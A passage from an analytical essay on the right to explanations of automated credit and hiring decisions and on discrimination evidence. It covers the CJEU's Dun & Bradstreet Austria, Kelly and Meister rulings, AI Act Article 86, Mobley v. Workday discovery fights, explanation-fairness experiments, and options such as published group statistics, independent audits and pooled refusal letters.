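The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Yet the score the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

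CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes alone. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

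In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how.

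The expert's list of scores was harder to deal with because it concerned other people. The court held that if a company believes disclosing such material to the applicant would expose third parties' data or trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret.

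This is a sensible way to check an explanation that the applicant has reason to distrust, as CK did. But it checks only whether the explanation is accurate, and the payslip lender's letter would pass that check. The right to an explanation of one's own score doesn't require the court to compare groups.

### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right may miss, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

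The right in Article 86 covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone like CK would probably still rely on the GDPR.

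The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to most hiring and credit systems, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because it is in a different chapter and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A rejected applicant could argue that the right already exists. A company could answer that the right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in rules that do not apply yet. Until a court settles this, applicants facing a fully automated decision can rely more safely on the GDPR.

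### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The GDPR includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation in its "special categories" of data, which organisations may use only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European auditor can compare women and men under the ordinary data protection rules.

The AI Act as originally adopted let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It also had to restrict access to the data, and delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. The Omnibus extends this kind of permission beyond high-risk systems and keeps the strict necessity test.

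This helps a developer that wants to test its own model, but the conditions also forbid passing the data on to other parties. An outside auditor may therefore have to work on the company's premises, send the company calculations to run, or find another legal basis for access. The permission also does not require applicants to reveal their ethnic origin, so the records may still be incomplete.

### Kelly and Meister

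European claimants had trouble getting evidence about other candidates long before employers used AI. Patrick Kelly was refused a place in vocational training in Ireland. He believed he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman who received an offer, so he asked a court to order the university to disclose the other candidates' qualifications.

*CJEU*, a case summary from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports the Court of Justice's July 2011 ruling that EU law did not entitle Kelly to the information. Even where a claimant can obtain such information, confidentiality rules may limit access. But the court added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the discrimination rules, and left the Irish court to decide whether it did so in this case.

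Galina Meister had even less evidence. She was born in 1961, held a Russian engineering degree that Germany recognised, and applied twice to a company for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and wanted to see the file of the person hired.

In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Meister, a rejected job applicant, had no right even to learn whether the company had hired anyone. However, a national court could count a complete refusal to give information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination, along with the facts that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had twice failed to interview her. If these facts together raised a presumption of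 discrimination, the company would have to disprove it.

Meister still lost. The German Federal Labour Court found no evidence of discrimination and held that the company's silence alone could not establish the presumption, the National Law Review reports. The rule on refusals therefore mainly helps claimants who already have other evidence.

Someone in Meister's position today might get an explanation of an automated rejection under the GDPR, but it would not include the successful candidate's file. The court noted that national law may allow claimants to use statistics, but this helps little if the employer holds all the data. Wachter and colleagues point out that people who are discriminated against by an algorithm may also see no warning sign, such as an interviewer's remark, so they may never learn they have a case.

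National courts could use the arrangement from the Austrian credit case, examining other candidates' files in private and showing the claimant only what she needs. *Kelly* and *Meister* do not require them to do so. This would take judges time, and they would probably need an expert to analyse a large employer's data.

### Mobley v. Workday

American claimants can usually get more evidence from the other side than European claimants can, but *Mobley v. Workday* shows how a software contract can hinder this. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* mentions a rejection that reached him at 1:50 a.m.,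 less than an hour after he applied.

Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs believe Workday's software harms Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs pursue a disparate impact claim. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers control whom they reject.

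Mobley's own record can't establish whether Workday's recruiting software discriminated. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through the software and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had an equal and independent chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be less than 1 in 2,000. But applicants and jobs differ so much that this calculation is weak evidence of discrimination. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer was involved, but it doesn't show whether the computer treated older or Black applicants differently.

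#### The fight over the data

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2025), the plaintiffs first asked Workday for data on the group membership of people in its bias evaluations. Workday said that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this.

A year later, on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on several further requests. A law firm's account by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, gives the results:

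| What the plaintiffs wanted | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data on applicants to Workday's customers | Refused | Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand |
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice |
| Workday's own workforce and federal contractor reports | Granted | Workday uses the same tools, so the reports bear on what it knew about possible disparities |

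The first refusal was based on the contract between Workday and its customers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the contract's provision that each customer "owns all right, title and interest" to its content. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers they had already approached told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work this out together.

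The refusal to hand over the bias tests creates an awkward incentive. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing so that it stays confidential. A company that follows this advice may learn about a gap without an applicant ever finding out. If it wants to use the same tests to reassure customers or a regulator, it could lose that protection. (Merely announcing that it tests for bias did not cost Workday its protection.)

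The reports that Workday does have to disclose are a poor substitute, because they can show the make-up of Workday's own workforce but not how its software scored applicants at other companies. According to CDF Labor Law, the court recognised that even imperfect statistics have some value in showing disparate impact.

#### Where the case stands

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that one plaintiff could not add a further claim to the revised complaint. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of classes of applicants.

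Workday opposed this on 10 November. It also asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of them. A hearing on both questions is due on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages. The 15,000 people can state their own ages, but to calculate selection rates, the expert would need the ages of everyone who applied, including the people hired.

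Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit will mostly report rejections whether or not the employer used the features. It would be better to compare the hiring rates of all older and younger applicants at both sets of employers, but this again requires the missing data.

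### Whether explanations help people notice unfair decisions

If applicants can't obtain evidence about groups, their explanations would be more useful if they at least helped people recognise unfair treatment. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Models*, with more than 160 online workers. The participants judged the fairness of predictions about reoffending based on the COMPAS data. They saw one of four kinds of explanation:

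- the influence of each input on the prediction
- the reoffending rates of people who shared each of the defendant's characteristics
- similar cases from the past
- changes to the defendant's characteristics that would have altered the prediction.

The explanations based on changes were the best at exposing individual cases in which race had affected the prediction, probably because they showed participants directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different one. Explanations based on similar cases tended to make the model seem less fair in general. People's existing views about using algorithms in such decisions also affected their judgments.

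The form of an explanation can therefore change how fair a model seems without any change to the model. Its effect on what people do is just as important. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to guess someone's occupation from a short biography and an AI system's recommendation. The explanations highlighted words that had influenced the recommendation.

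When the highlighted words were clearly about gender, participants thought the system was less fair and more often overrode recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. They were more inclined to accept the system's stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. The explanations didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones in either case.

Both experiments used people with no personal stake in the result, and someone who was actually refused might read the letter more suspiciously. Still, the finding about relevant-looking words is a problem for anyone who relies on applicants to detect discrimination, because the inputs most likely to hide it are those that look relevant, such as payslip income. A regulator should not treat satisfied applicants or a lack of complaints as good evidence that a model is fair.

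### Explaining inequality that comes from outside the model

Even a reader who recognises a proxy may not know whether the model is at fault. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (2025), Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should also expose inequality that the model records accurately. They borrow the mathematician Paola Lopez's distinction between socio-technical bias, where inequality makes the data misrepresent people, and societal bias, where the data correctly represent an unequal society.

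Lopez's example is an algorithm from the Austrian public employment service that predicted people's chances of finding work. Being a woman, having care responsibilities or being a citizen of a non-European country lowered the prediction. The service planned to support only people with a medium predicted chance, between 25% and 66%. Being a woman could therefore move someone from the high band to the medium one, which would give her support, or from the medium band to the low one, which would take it away. An explanation that mentioned only the lower prediction would be true in both cases.

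Fahimi and colleagues apply the idea to two invented letters. In one, a technology company tells an applicant that it rejected her partly because she went to an all-female college. The college is an obvious proxy for gender, and they treat the letter as a basis for a legal claim. In the other, a bank refuses a loan and gives three reasons: the age of the applicant's oldest bank account, the number of credit cards and the lack of a property loan.

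The property loan looks neutral to anyone who doesn't know that past discrimination left women owning less property than men. Fahimi and colleagues class this as societal bias, because they consider a property loan a legitimate sign of financial reliability. They argue that the explanation should prompt social or political change, since the bank can't correct the inequality by adjusting its model.

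This is a useful reason to include some background in an explanation, but the two kinds of bias are harder to separate than the examples suggest, as Fahimi and colleagues partly acknowledge. The letter can't show whether property loans predict repayment equally well for women and men. Even if they do, the bank may have an equally good alternative that disadvantages women less, such as a record of paying rent on time. The bank can therefore still be partly responsible for a bias that began outside the model.

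They also expect too much from the hiring letter. They suggest it could support a complaint by documenting that the system systematically disadvantaged equally qualified women. The letter is good evidence about one woman, but showing a systematic disadvantage would require comparing many applicants. Their suggested fix, adding synthetic CVs to balance the sexes in the data, might not work either. If past recruiters marked women down, artificial CVs modelled on those decisions would repeat the bias.

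Adding background would cost a company little money, but it has little reason to volunteer that one of its inputs disadvantages women. A regulator or consumer group could instead publish a list of common reasons for refusal and what researchers know about each one. An applicant given the reason "no property loan" could then look it up.

### Three ways to serve both needs

#### Publishing group statistics with individual reasons

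The payslip lender could state in each letter that it approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. Applicants would then learn of the gap, and researchers could follow it over time. If lenders regularly published a standard measure, such as Wachter and colleagues' conditional demographic disparity, claimants would not each have to obtain the figures themselves.

The lender would first have to record or estimate applicants' groups. It would also give every refused applicant evidence to use against it, so few lenders are likely to do this voluntarily. Some applicants would also misread the figures. Of the 580 people the lender refused in group B, 460 (79%) really did have a total income below 3,000 dollars, so correcting the payslip problem would not have got them a loan.

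An employer's totals can hide gaps that favour women in one job and men in another. Publishing figures for each job would expose these gaps, but figures for small groups can reveal what happened to individuals. If a firm reports that it rejected all three of its disabled applicants, anyone who knows one of them will learn that this person was rejected. A minimum group size would prevent this, but it would also leave the smallest groups out of the figures.

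#### Giving independent auditors access to records

An independent auditor can examine individual files and compare groups without publishing the files or the comparisons. New York's financial regulator examined files and compared groups in its Apple Card investigation. An independent audit is the most reliable of the three approaches because the auditor can check the company's claims against its records.

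It is also the most expensive, because someone has to pay the auditor, protect the data and stop the company from choosing an auditor who will favor it. The refused applicant also has to trust a result she can't check herself. In Europe, where the law limits passing on special-category data, auditors would need a clear exception or a secure way to work inside the company.

The Workday case shows that auditors need access to evidence from everyone who holds part of it. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate ownership of their applicant data, scoring data and any bias test results before signing with a vendor. It also warns that a court or agency may infer adverse impact if an employer fails to keep data on it. That gives employers a reason to keep records, but a legal duty to give auditors access would be more dependable than hoping to obtain the records in a lawsuit.

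#### Pooling individual explanations

A consumer group could collect refusal letters from many applicants and look for patterns. The lender would not have to cooperate, and applicants could state which protected group they belong to. PreCoF also pools explanations, but an auditor using it can generate one for every refused person, whereas a consumer group gets only the letters that people choose to send.

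That choice can reverse the result. Suppose the group asks people refused by the payslip lender to send in their letters and state their total income. In group A, all 20 people with enough total income respond, as do 38 of the 380 others. In group B, a tenth of those with enough total income and a tenth of the others respond, perhaps because fewer people there have heard of the campaign. The lender's mistake then appears in 20 of 58 letters from group A (34%) and 12 of 58 from group B (21%). Among all refused applicants, it affected 5% in group A and 21% in group B.

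The letters also leave out everyone the lender approved, so the consumer group cannot calculate selection rates from them. To do so, it would have to recruit people before they apply, then collect the results from all of them. This would take longer and cost more, but avoid much of the distortion from people deciding whether to respond after a refusal.

Pooling the letters may expose trade secrets, even though each one reveals little. If the lender that scores income, job tenure and late payments tells a refused applicant exactly how much more income he needs, he learns one combination of inputs that lies on its cut-off. Three such combinations would generally be enough to work out the whole rule, apart from the scale of the points. Working out a commercial model would take far more letters, but a lender could reasonably object to disclosing precise figures to thousands of people. Rounding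 the figures would protect the model better but make the advice less exact.

Pooled letters are therefore better for choosing which lenders to audit than for deciding whether one has discriminated.
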